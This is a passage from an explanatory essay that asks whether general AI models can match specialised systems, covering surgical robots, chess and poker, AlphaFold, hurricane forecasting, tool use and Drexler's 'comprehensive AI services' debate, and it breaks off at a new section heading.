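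But the world-action model isn't a narrow specialist, because it started from a network trained to predict general video. The study therefore doesn't show that general training is a handicap. It suggests that learning how scenes move may prepare a network for surgery better than learning to connect pictures with words, but the two models also differ in design, and the study can't separate the effects of design from those of training.

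Tests on a real da Vinci robot also had mixed results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, trained ACT, π0 and GR00T-H to cut a clipped duct or artery next to the gallbladder. Each model learned either from 700 demonstrations on a plastic gallbladder, or from those plus 700 surgical videos. The videos had no record of the instruments' movements, so a program estimated them from the images. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts.

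| Model | Plastic organ, demonstrations only | Plastic organ, with video | Animal tissue, demonstrations only | Animal tissue, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 16 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| π0 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| GR00T-H | 16 | 14 | 4 | 11 |

On animal tissue, ACT had 11 more successes with the videos, and π0 and GR00T-H had seven more each. With the videos, ACT did at least as well as GR00T-H, despite having no earlier training. π0 came last in every column, even with the same data for this task as ACT, so that data can't be the only reason it did worse.

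In a needle exercise, doubling the number of demonstrations on a practice pad from 500 to 1,000 didn't help ACT or π0 on pig organs, where both still failed in all 20 attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead added 500 surgical videos, ACT succeeded ten times and π0 five times.

When the team replaced the estimated movements with zeros, most of the benefit disappeared. This test probably understates the value of unlabelled video, because training on zeros teaches the model to stay still, which is worse than giving it no information. Unlabelled video did help in the simulation study.

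### When surgical tasks interfere with one another

A general surgical model would also have to learn many tasks at once. In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four general robot models on eight simulated tasks, from picking up gauze to stopping a bleed. They grouped the tasks into three levels of difficulty, trained a separate copy of each model for each level and gave each copy 50 attempts per task.

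The results were poor and very uneven. OpenVLA had the highest average success rate, about 25%. It touched the right tissue with a cauterising instrument in 76% of attempts but picked up a needle in only 2%. π0 picked up gauze 76% of the time and never managed the cauterising task. No model stopped the simulated bleed more than once in 50 attempts.

SmolVLA, the smallest of the four, showed clear negative transfer. It picked up the gauze 82% of the time after training on that task alone, but never after training on the three easiest tasks together. With only about half a billion parameters, it may have lacked the capacity to learn all three. π0.7 learned far more tasks without falling behind its specialists, but it had a larger network and much more data.

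Sun and colleagues had only about 800 demonstrations for all eight tasks, and they adjusted the models by training small sets of added weights. More data and fuller training might have reduced the conflicts. The researchers mostly blame the endoscope, whose narrow view makes depth hard to judge and often hides the target. A specialist with the same camera would face that problem too. The benchmark shows that these general models are bad at surgery, but it includes no specialist, so it doesn't show that a specialist would be better.

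### From household robots to superhuman surgery

Household robots are starting to follow the same pattern as language models. Broad training makes a robot flexible, practice produces strong specialists, and the next general model incorporates what they learned. Surgical robots are at an earlier stage. General models need surgical data before they are useful in surgery, and a small specialist model can still match them when trained on the right examples.

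Data scarcity also makes it harder for a competent robot to become superhuman. A robot that copies demonstrations has no obvious way to become much better than the people who gave them. Physical Intelligence improved its specialists through trial and error, which is acceptable for handling shirts but not for operating on patients. Surgical robots could practise in simulation instead. Nelson and colleagues trained a model for nine kinds of robot that predicts what the camera will show after a given series of movements. Its predictions were less accurate for tissue than for practice equipment, because tissue changes shape, reflects light and disappears behind the instruments. A robot could learn incorrect movements from such errors.

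Long operations also require very high reliability at each step. On pork belly, GR00T-H averaged 64% success across the 29 steps of a complete suture when the team tested each step separately. It never failed at tying the knots, but it cut the thread in only two or three attempts out of ten. Nelson and colleagues list success rates for 18 of the steps in their text. If the steps are independent and the robot gets one try at each, multiplying these rates gives it about a one in 5,600 chance of completing just those 18. Retries would improve the odds, but to complete all 29 steps on the first try 90% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each one about 99.6% of the time.

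Pork belly also doesn't bleed or move, and GR00T-H has no way to detect torn tissue or a broken instrument. Surgeons deal with such problems during ordinary operations, and a superhuman system would have to handle them with fewer complications than the best surgeons. No robot in these studies operated by itself on a living patient, so there are no complication rates to compare.

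## Can general models match game engines and scientific simulators?

Most of the specialised systems compared so far started out as general language or robot models. Chess engines, protein predictors and weather models were built for one problem from the start. Their designers chose the inputs, the outputs and often the whole architecture to suit that problem, so these systems should be the hardest for a general model to match.

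### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, the program that beat Stockfish at chess in 2017, combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the search repeats three steps many thousands of times:

1. The program follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
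2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The program adds this evaluation to the running average for every move on the path.

In the first step, the program always follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, n is the number of times the program has followed it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant.

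Suppose that c is 1 and that the program has followed one move 32 times and another 4 times. The first has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.6, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 6/33 = 0.61. The second has an average of 0.45 and a probability of 0.3, so it scores 0.45 + 0.3 × 6/5 = 0.81. The program has hardly examined the second move, so it tries that move next even though the move looks slightly worse. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has followed most often.

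AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, using a neural network to guide its search for moves. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selects and the results of the games, which improves later searches.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules, the board layout and a search algorithm, but no human games. They used the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and trained a separate network for each, so AlphaZero, like DreamerV3, is a general method for producing specialised systems.

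### Language models at chess

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several general models play 32 games each against eight engines of different strengths. They converted the results to the rating scale of the chess website Lichess. For comparison, they rated the neural network from Leela, an AlphaZero-like chess engine, without search. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives the network's rating as 2987.

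| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Gemini would be a strong club player, but on these figures the median grandmaster should score about 95% against it and Leela's network about 99%. A rating based on 32 games could easily be off by 100 points, but the rating gaps here are much larger. Leela is also much stronger when it can search.

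Newer general models don't seem to have caught up. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a hobby leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996 after 61 games, and Gemini 3 Pro, which is ten months older, is rated 1963. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867 after only 11 games, so its true rating could be anywhere from about 1640 to 2100. The leaderboard's scale may differ from the one in the table, so these ratings are comparable only with one another.

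Occasional bad moves explain much of the gap. Bhaskar and colleagues count a move as a mistake if it lowers a player's expected win rate by at least 10%. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's preferred move was a mistake 11.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.2%. At those rates, each would make four or five mistakes in a 40-move game, and a grandmaster can often win after an opponent makes just one.

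Familiar openings can hide this weakness. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran chess matches between general models from early 2026, which had no tools or list of legal moves. The models played about equally well in the opening, which they may partly have memorised, but the quality of their play differed more later. The two best models, both versions of Gemini 3, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game because of illegal or badly formatted moves. DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five, mostly later in the game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) used new, computer-generated positions that no model could have memorised. Every leading model solved fewer than 40% of them when the test came out in December 2025, while the two best of five human players solved 75% of a sample.

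Language models also rely on slow written reasoning to play chess as well as they do. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra does badly on chess puzzles when it can't write out its reasoning. Leela's network, by contrast, plays better than most grandmasters in a single pass. General models don't yet have the judgement of positions that training has stored in Leela's weights.

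### A chess network inside a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues tried to give a language model that judgement directly. Their system, Queen, joins Leela's network to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters. Extra layers let the language model use the chess network's internal numbers while it writes. The team first trained these layers on questions about positions, such as which pieces could give check. They then taught the system to explain its moves, using examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, and improved it in a loop that resembles AlphaZero's:

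1. Queen explains a position and suggests three promising moves.
2. It explains the positions that those moves lead to.
3. Another language model merges these explanations into a better explanation of the original position.
4. The team discards the new explanation if Stockfish finds that its line of play is worse than the old one.
5. Queen trains on the explanations that remain.

Seven rounds of training raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's. But Queen contains a specialist network, and Stockfish checked its training examples, so its success doesn't show that a general model can match specialists on its own.

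The team also trained a version that read a written list of the pieces instead of using Leela's network. It lost all 32 games, and the team gave it a rating of 514, as it did for other systems that lost every game. Novaknown reports this as the language model's rating without the engine, but it isn't a real measurement of strength. The team also tested this version before the seven rounds of improvement, when the full system had reached only 1782. The result shows that Leela's network gave Queen a much better start, but it doesn't show that a language model can't learn chess from text.

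Another version kept Leela's network but skipped the questions about positions. It also had a rating of 514, so the chess network didn't help until the language model had learned to interpret it.

The choice of chess examples also mattered. When the team replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with ones generated from Stockfish's old handwritten rules, the starting rating rose from 1782 to 2115. After three rounds of improvement, this version still led, 2497 to 2346. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) also found that chess training could make up for a lack of size. Their fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, a small general model, approached the strength of much larger reasoning models.

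### Games with hidden information

Unlike chess, where both players can see the whole board, poker hides some cards from each player. The value of a bet depends on what the opponent infers from it, so a program can't simply search for the best move.

Suppose the pot in poker contains 100 chips and a player bets another 100. The opponent must risk 100 chips to win 200, so calling breaks even if exactly one-third of such bets are bluffs. A player who bluffs more often loses to an opponent who always calls, and one who bluffs less often wins too little with good hands, because opponents can safely fold. Specialist programs approximate an equilibrium, a mixture of actions that no opponent can exploit. One of them, Libratus, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, winning 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is a fixed bet that one player has to make at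 the start of each hand.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten general models play the same kind of poker for a total of 900,000 hands. The models played every sequence of deals twice, swapping cards the second time, to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 did best, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. This is three times Libratus's margin, but Libratus was playing professionals. Four models lost money overall, which an equilibrium strategy can't do on average when players take turns in each seat.

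The best chess player of the group, Gemini 3 Pro, was one of those four. It lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands, probably in part because it folded too easily. When it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time, more often than any other model. Skill at one strategy game didn't guarantee skill at another. The tournament didn't include a specialist like Libratus, so its results don't measure how far behind the best general model was.

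Specialised systems have continued to improve at games with more hidden information. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash, a 2022 system, ranked third among expert players on an online site. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced a stronger program, Ataraxos, which won 15, drew four and lost one of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever. Its developers used the same techniques to build separate strong AIs for a shorter version of Stratego and two card games.

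Games that involve negotiating in words are more favourable to general models, because players need to use language. In Diplomacy, players make and break alliances in private conversations. Cicero, which reached human level in 2022, combined a language model with a separate planning system that chose its moves. In the *Game Arena* version of Werewolf, eight players debate which two of them are secretly killing the others. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating at Werewolf despite its poor results at poker, but it was compared only with other general models.

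### Unfamiliar games

AlphaZero needs exact rules and millions of practice games, while general models can start playing with much less. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based worlds in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Astra used a compact notation to write down the rules it had inferred, then used those rules to plan.

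General models have also become much better at Earthborne Rangers, a long adventure board game. Epoch AI's *earthborne rangers benchmark* let models play many times and take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 barely improved with practice and finished far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch AI has found that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

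These results may matter more for real strategy than chess ratings do. Military commanders and company directors face opponents whose options nobody can fully list, and they can't rehearse a campaign a million times. A specialised system trained like AlphaZero would first need an accurate simulation of the conflict.

A general model can also write a specialist program, which then makes the rapid decisions during play. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each language model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, a fast war game. It scales scores so that the best human-written program gets 100 and the weakest demonstration program gets 0. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are roughly tied for first among the language models.

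### What AlphaFold builds in

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence. It first looks up related proteins, many of them from other species. If the amino acids at two positions, such as 20 and 75, have tended to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one had to compensate for a change in the other.

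The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, so a chain of 300 needs 90,000 entries. It updates each entry using triangles of amino acids. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 4 units from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 units apart.

The last part of the network places each amino acid in space as a small rigid piece. Its calculations give the same shape whichever way the protein is facing. For example, a quarter turn moves an atom from (3, 4, 0) to (−4, 3, 0) but leaves it 5 units from the centre. A network that works with raw coordinates has to learn that both sets of numbers can describe the same protein.

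AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, removed some of this built-in knowledge. It does less processing of related sequences. It also replaces the rigid pieces with a network that starts from random atom positions and gradually refines them, as many image generators do with pixels. During training, the example structures are rotated at random, so the network learns from examples how to handle rotation, which was built into AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs. Though simpler in these ways, it was more accurate on many problems and could also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

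Apple's SimpleFold, from 2025, went further by removing the table of pairs and the triangles. It uses ordinary transformer layers and a language model trained on protein sequences, and it was competitive with specialised designs. But most of the roughly nine million structures it learned from were predictions by earlier AI systems such as AlphaFold 2. A plain transformer could learn the skill once a more specialised network had supplied enough examples. π0.7 similarly learned from recordings of robot specialists.

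SimpleFold is still a specialist, since it only predicts structures. Intern-S1-Pro is a general model that did well on some of the earlier protein tests, but those tests required labels or scores rather than structures. A protein with 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen. To write out their positions as text, a general model would have to produce about 7,200 numbers, three for each atom, and they would all have to be consistent with one another.

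### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather models vary in how specialised they are. GraphCast predicts conditions all over the globe, but a coastal town may mainly want to know a hurricane's path and wind strength. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) tested AI weather models on tropical cyclones (which include hurricanes and typhoons) from 2023. The models predicted the storms' paths well, but their intensity forecasts needed correction or extra training to be realistic.

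GraphCast can underestimate a storm's strongest winds partly because its grid points are about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, which is too coarse to show the narrow ring of those winds around the storm's eye. The way developers train such models is another cause. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and that winds will reach 60 metres a second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35 for both towns, so a model trained to minimise that error will predict a much weaker storm than the one that arrives.

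Adding a specialised component can correct much of this. *DaYu-TC* (2026) adds a detailed regional model to a global one. On 16 Pacific storms from 2023, the regional model reduced the error in maximum wind speed by 22% to 33%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. It also reduced the errors of three other global models by 23% to 29% without retraining. In *AIFS-TC* (2026), a simple correction makes a European general weather model competitive with the leading operational systems at forecasting storm intensity.

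Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on general weather records and on the paths and strengths of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model produces dozens of possible futures instead of one average. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it predicted storms' paths more accurately than the leading conventional models. *Nature* published the model in August 2026.

The direct training on cyclones may not have been necessary. In *TC-Next*, Wang and Chen (2026) trained a separate network to estimate a storm's position and strength from ordinary weather forecasts and satellite images. They applied it to the general part of DeepMind's forecasts for the 2025 season in the western Pacific, up to 24 hours ahead. It predicted intensity more accurately than DeepMind's own storm tracker, and its path predictions were at least comparable. Much of the information about a storm's strength may therefore already have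 been in the general forecast. However, the satellite images gave their network an advantage, and their comparison used a single forecast, whereas DeepMind's model is designed to provide a range.

Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, is general within Earth science. Its developers trained one network with 1.3 billion parameters on many kinds of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it for air pollution, ocean waves, cyclone paths and high-resolution weather. It beat existing operational forecasts on most measures in all four areas. This is good evidence for shared training, but each task had its own fine-tuned version, and none of these versions can write text. Comparisons like these test generality within weather forecasting, not whether a language model could learn to forecast.

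### Can a video model replace a simulator?

Video world models seem to offer a more general kind of simulation. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene a user can explore. It produces 24 frames a second and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. The network has learned from video how water and falling rocks usually look, so no programmer has to write equations for them.

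A scene can look right and be physically wrong. A dropped object falls

d = ½ × g × t²

metres in t seconds, where g is about 9.8, so it should fall 4.9 metres in the first second. If a generated ball falls 4.4 metres, its gravity is 10% too weak. Few viewers would notice, but the error would ruin an engineering calculation.

Motamed and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, filmed real events such as collisions and flowing liquids. They gave video models the start of each film and compared the models' continuations with what actually happened. Because repeats of the same event vary, the team filmed each one twice and counted the similarity between the two films as 100%. The best model scored about 30%. The most realistic-looking videos didn't have the most accurate physics. The score is less useful now than the method, because newer models have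 replaced those tested.

Even with more accurate physics, a video of air flowing over a wing wouldn't contain the pressure at each point, which an engineer needs to calculate lift. Video models also have no equivalent of a numerical simulator's grid setting, which users can make finer to check accuracy. If a second run on the finer grid gives nearly the same answer, the original grid was probably fine enough.

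Learned simulators such as GraphCast avoid the first problem because they predict physical quantities. GraphCast can make forecasts without a conventional numerical simulator, but it learned from a record of past weather that scientists had produced by combining observations with such a simulator. The record fills gaps between weather stations with values that fit the laws of physics.

### Is it the design or the data?

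General models may perform worse than these specialised systems because their architecture is unsuitable, or because nobody has trained them on the same data in a suitable format.

In chess, the evidence favours data and format as the reasons general language models judge positions less well. The Leela network that Bhaskar and colleagues tested is also a transformer, with only 240 million parameters and one token for each of the 64 squares. General language models use the same basic architecture and are far larger, so lack of capacity is unlikely to be the problem. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by John Schultz also trained a single transformer on written records of several board games, including chess, Connect Four and Hex. Combined with search, it reached grandmaster level at chess. Data and format don't account for the benefit of search, which helps even a network with excellent judgement.

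The case is less clear for proteins and storms, where researchers can't produce unlimited data. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, but AlphaFold 2 had fewer than 200,000 measured structures, and DeepMind had records of only a few thousand cyclones. Built-in knowledge is most useful when examples are scarce. AlphaFold 2, for instance, didn't have to learn from its examples that a rotated protein has the same shape. SimpleFold shows that a plain design can work with abundant data, but it may have worked only because AlphaFold 2 had already generated much of that data.

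An experiment could separate these explanations by training four networks on the same measured protein structures, without any predictions from earlier AI systems:

| Network | Architecture | Other training | How it receives and produces structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | AlphaFold 2's | None | Specialised format |
| Plain specialist | Ordinary transformer | None | One token per amino acid, numerical coordinates |
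| General model | Ordinary transformer | Text, code and images | One token per amino acid, numerical coordinates |
| Text-only general model | Ordinary transformer | Text, code and images | Written text |

Each network would need the same access to related sequences and the same computing power for its work on proteins. The general models would also need additional computing power and enough parameters for everything else.

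If the plain specialist did worse than AlphaFold 2's design, the difference would be due to the architecture. If the general model did worse than the plain specialist, its other training would be interfering. A gap between the two general models would show how much writing structures as text hurts performance.

Researchers should then repeat the experiment with a tenth of the structures. If AlphaFold 2's advantage is much larger with the smaller set, its design mainly makes up for a lack of data, and a general model might catch up as laboratories measure more proteins. If the advantage stays the same, more data of the same kind probably won't be enough. A chess version would be easier to run because Stockfish can evaluate as many positions as researchers want, but that also makes chess a poor guide to fields where each new example has to come from a laboratory measurement or a real storm.

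## Is a general model that uses specialised tools one system or many?

A general model can predict protein structures without storing that skill in its weights if it can run AlphaFold. Developers now routinely give language models such tools, which are programs the model runs by writing a request in a fixed format. The model plans the work and sends parts of it to a chess engine, a protein predictor or a simulator.

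Suppose a chess player asks a model to explain a lost game. The work might go like this:

1. The model reads the moves and picks a position where the player may have gone wrong.
2. It writes a request that names Stockfish, describes the position in standard notation and sets a time limit.
3. The scaffold runs Stockfish and adds the best move and the expected result to the model's input.
4. The model compares this move with the player's and decides whether to check another position.
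5. It explains the mistake in words.

Stockfish can't read the question or write the explanation, and general language models judge chess positions far worse than Stockfish does. The performance of the combination depends on how well the model delegates. If the model sends 95% of problems to the right tool in the right form, and the tool solves 99% of those, the tool solves about 94% of all the problems. Mistakes in the other 5% can be hard to notice. For example, Stockfish will still return a strong move if the model tells it that the wrong player is to move.

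A coordinator can also make the result worse by overruling a tool's good answer. People did this in "advanced chess", where each player may consult an engine. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, recounts that people once contributed a lot by choosing among the engines' suggestions. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong mouse click. A language model choosing chess moves should likewise almost always defer to an engine such as Stockfish.

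### When do the parts make one system?

It helps to ask who sets the goal, whether the parts learn together, and what ability disappears if someone removes a part.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal? | Do the parts learn together? | What happens without one part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon with a conventional surgical robot | The surgeon | No. The surgeon improves with practice, but the robot stays the same | The surgeon can still do many operations by hand. The robot can do none alone |
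| Mixture of experts | The user, for the whole network | Yes. Training adjusts the router and the experts together | Without the router, nothing works. Without one expert, answers on many subjects may get worse |
| Language model that calls Stockfish | The user and the language model | No. Each was complete before anyone connected them | The language model plays like a club player. Stockfish plays as well as ever but can't discuss the game |

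By these tests, the surgeon has a tool, the mixture of experts is one system, and the language model and Stockfish are two systems in one product.

Removing a part also shows where a skill comes from. If Stockfish alone plays as well as a general model that uses Stockfish, the combined system's chess rating is really Stockfish's, and the general model hasn't matched the specialist. A customer who only wants good chess advice may not care. Explaining a lost game, though, requires both parts, so that skill doesn't come from either one alone.

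Some arrangements fall between one system and many. In Queen, the language model needed training before it could use Leela's chess network, so the two depend on each other much more closely than a language model and Stockfish do.

### Models that build their own specialists

A general model can also make the tool it needs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, does this by evolving programs. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores each attempt. Gemini models propose changes, the surrounding software runs and scores the new versions, and the best ones become examples for the next round.

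AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The saving grows when a program treats a large grid as a 4-by-4 arrangement of smaller grids and applies the method again to each of those. A grid with 1,024 rows allows five levels, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. AlphaTensor, DeepMind's earlier specialised system for this kind of problem, had improved on Strassen's count for 4-by-4 grids only in a simplified arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

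In September 2025, other Google researchers reported similar success with forecasting. Their system used a language model together with a search through possible programs, and it produced 14 models that beat the US Centers for Disease Control's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions when tested on past data. General models can also write a StarCraft-playing program in an hour.

In these cases, the finished product is a specialised system that runs without the general model, which fits the view that narrow systems do narrow jobs best. But one general system could be enough if it can produce the right specialised system on demand. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that quickly becomes superhuman at new tasks, and a general model that writes specialised systems comes close to that.

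Both Google systems needed a reliable automatic score. A computer can quickly count multiplications or compare a forecast with recorded admissions, but nobody can score a new surgical technique that way, so the method doesn't yet work for every job.

### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI might become superhuman at everything without any general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job. Writers on AI risk had usually pictured a single system that pursues its own goals and improves itself.

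People want AI to do particular jobs, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft. Drexler argues that no single job requires every ability, so nobody needs to put every ability in one system. New jobs will keep appearing, but an AI service can develop new services to do them. Together, the services would then be as general as any single agent.

Drexler's main analogy is to human organisations. A company can do things that no employee could do alone, because its chemists, accountants and engineers learn and work separately. Drexler argues that a single network doing all their work would have to recreate this division of labour internally, where people couldn't inspect it.

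A limited job can still require broad knowledge. A translation system benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Drexler therefore distinguishes broad knowledge from a broad role and from long-term goals.

To match jobs to services, Drexler suggests describing each as a list of numbers and looking for lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure is

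similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of list a, treated as an arrow. If a task has the list (3, 4), a service at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. The system would choose the first. If no service were close enough, a slower service could build one. Real lists would have many more numbers, and training would have to set them so that nearby services really were good at the task.

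Drexler sees safety advantages in this arrangement. Developers could test each part separately, independent systems could look for flaws in one another's work, and the system that develops a product wouldn't have to be part of that product. But he admits that there is no sharp line between safe services and a dangerous agent, and that powerful services would make such an agent easier to build. He also thinks someone would probably build one unless others actively prevented it.

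### Why an integrated agent might win

Branwen's essay is older than Drexler's report, so it isn't a reply to it. Its target is the idea that AI should only advise people, who would then decide what to do. One objection is speed. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed it up by a factor of at most

1 / h.

A human who takes half of the time limits the gain to a factor of two, which would be crippling in high-frequency trading.

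Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, reached professional strength by copying human games but became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so Gwern argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best adviser, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

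None of this shows that the agent has to be general. AlphaGo learned by acting, but it could only play Go. Drexler's collection could contain thousands of specialised agents, so Gwern's argument is stronger against keeping a human involved in every decision than against dividing work among services.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, criticised the idea of dividing work among services in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), because some tasks don't split neatly. Writing a critique of Drexler's ideas, for example, required keeping an overall impression of them in mind while drawing on a wide range of other knowledge, so one service could hardly understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

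Ngo also noted that people use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need the same abilities, combining the services is more efficient, especially if the combined system can pick up new tasks quickly. Ngo expected that a system would perform worse if its modules could exchange only information people can understand than if it learned its own internal connections.

Even a successful collection would need an overseer to coordinate it. Ngo worried that this overseer would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and enough time to carry out complex plans, which would make it much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Drexler could answer that the overseer would itself consist of limited services, but that raises the same question of how well those services would work together.

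### What developers have built since 2019

Ngo was right about shared abilities. Drexler saw little benefit in merging everyday work in organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but people now use the same language model for all four. Many specialised models start as copies of a general model, and developers can merge several of them back into one network while keeping most of their improvements. Drexler has since acknowledged that language models weaken this part of his argument.

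Drexler was closer to the truth about the remaining specialists. The best chess engines, protein predictors and weather models are still separate programs that a general model can call. People can usually read these calls, so readable connections have been less of a handicap than Ngo expected. Robots are a partial exception, because the two networks in Figure's Helix communicate through a learned list of numbers.

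*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an online debate from 2023, shows how the same evidence can support either answer. One participant argued that Drexler had predicted a modular world, but the field had produced "three big labs with three big foundation models", and every copy of a model shared the same knowledge. The other replied that GPT-4 was still a limited service that didn't pursue long-term plans, and that it could take on specialised roles, much as people with general abilities take specialised jobs.

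Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train general models for long tasks with many steps and tools. This supports the first participant's and Gwern's prediction that customers would want systems that finish a job instead of advising on it. But a model that finishes a long programming job and then stops is still providing a service in Drexler's sense. Drexler's collection now has a general model at its centre, which is roughly the overseer Ngo worried about.

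### When a small specialist is cheaper

Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favour specialisation, because customers will abandon models that cost too much or aren't accurate enough for their field. This is most plausible for simple jobs that a company repeats millions of times.

*Verdict* (Chouhan and Perry, 2026) describes a network for such jobs, with only 395 million parameters. It answers set questions about an email, invoice or security alert, such as whether it needs a reply and how urgent it is. The network reads the document once instead of once per question, so for a 500-token email with five 60-token questions, it processes 800 tokens instead of 2,800. In the paper's tests, this made it 2.7 to 2.8 times as fast when it handled eight cases together.

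On a test of office decisions, the specialised system Verdict chose the expected answer 80.1% of the time. Jev, TypeSafe AI's system for choosing between options, did so 73.4% of the time without training on these particular tasks. Verdict's higher score isn't a clear win, because a small AI model supplied the expected answers, and the test's creators warn that a score much above 75% mostly reflects that model's quirks. Jev beat Verdict on three general reading tests. Verdict's clearest advantage was speed. Running on a local machine, it was 10 to 100 times as fast per case as Jev's online service.

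A company can use a router to send easy cases to a small model and the rest to a general one. Some routers predict from the request alone which model will be good enough. Others let the small model try first and pass the case on if its confidence is below a threshold. This second method works only if the small model is usually right when it is confident. With a threshold meant to keep it 90% accurate, Verdict could make 62% to 71% of its decisions without passing them on.

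To see when this saves money, suppose that a general model writes 400 tokens about each email. At $10 per million output tokens, GPT-6.2 Sol costs 0.4 cents per email. At $40, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 1.6 cents. Suppose also that a specialist costs $30,000 a year for examples, testing and retraining, plus about $9,000 to rent a graphics processor at $1 an hour around the clock. Ignoring what the general models charge for reading the email, the specialist pays for itself at

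emails per year = yearly cost of the specialist / (share it handles × general model's cost per email).

| Arrangement | Saving per email | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist replaces Astra | 1.6 cents | 2.4 million |
| Specialist replaces Sol | 0.4 cents | 9.8 million |
| Specialist handles 65% of emails, Sol the rest | 0.26 cents | 15 million |
| Specialist handles 12% of emails, Sol the rest | 0.046 cents | 84 million |

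The last row shows how easily routing can lose its benefit. If the specialist is confident about 65% of decisions and each email needs five independent decisions, it can settle all five for about 12% of emails (0.65⁵). In practice, a hard email probably makes several decisions hard at once, so the true share should be higher. The company can also send Sol only the unsettled questions, though Sol would still have to read the whole email.

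A general model has the advantage when a company has many different jobs to do. For 50 jobs of this kind, each with a million emails a year, Sol costs $200,000 in total, while 50 specialists sharing one graphics processor would cost about $1.5 million. The company would also have to test and update 50 models, whereas a better general model could improve all 50 jobs at once.

The break-even volume rises as general models get cheaper and falls as specialists do. If a general agent could build and maintain the email specialist for $3,000 a year instead of $30,000, replacing Sol with the specialist would save money above 3 million emails instead of 9.8 million. General models may therefore increase the number of specialists in use, even while they beat many existing ones.

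### Skills that nobody can score

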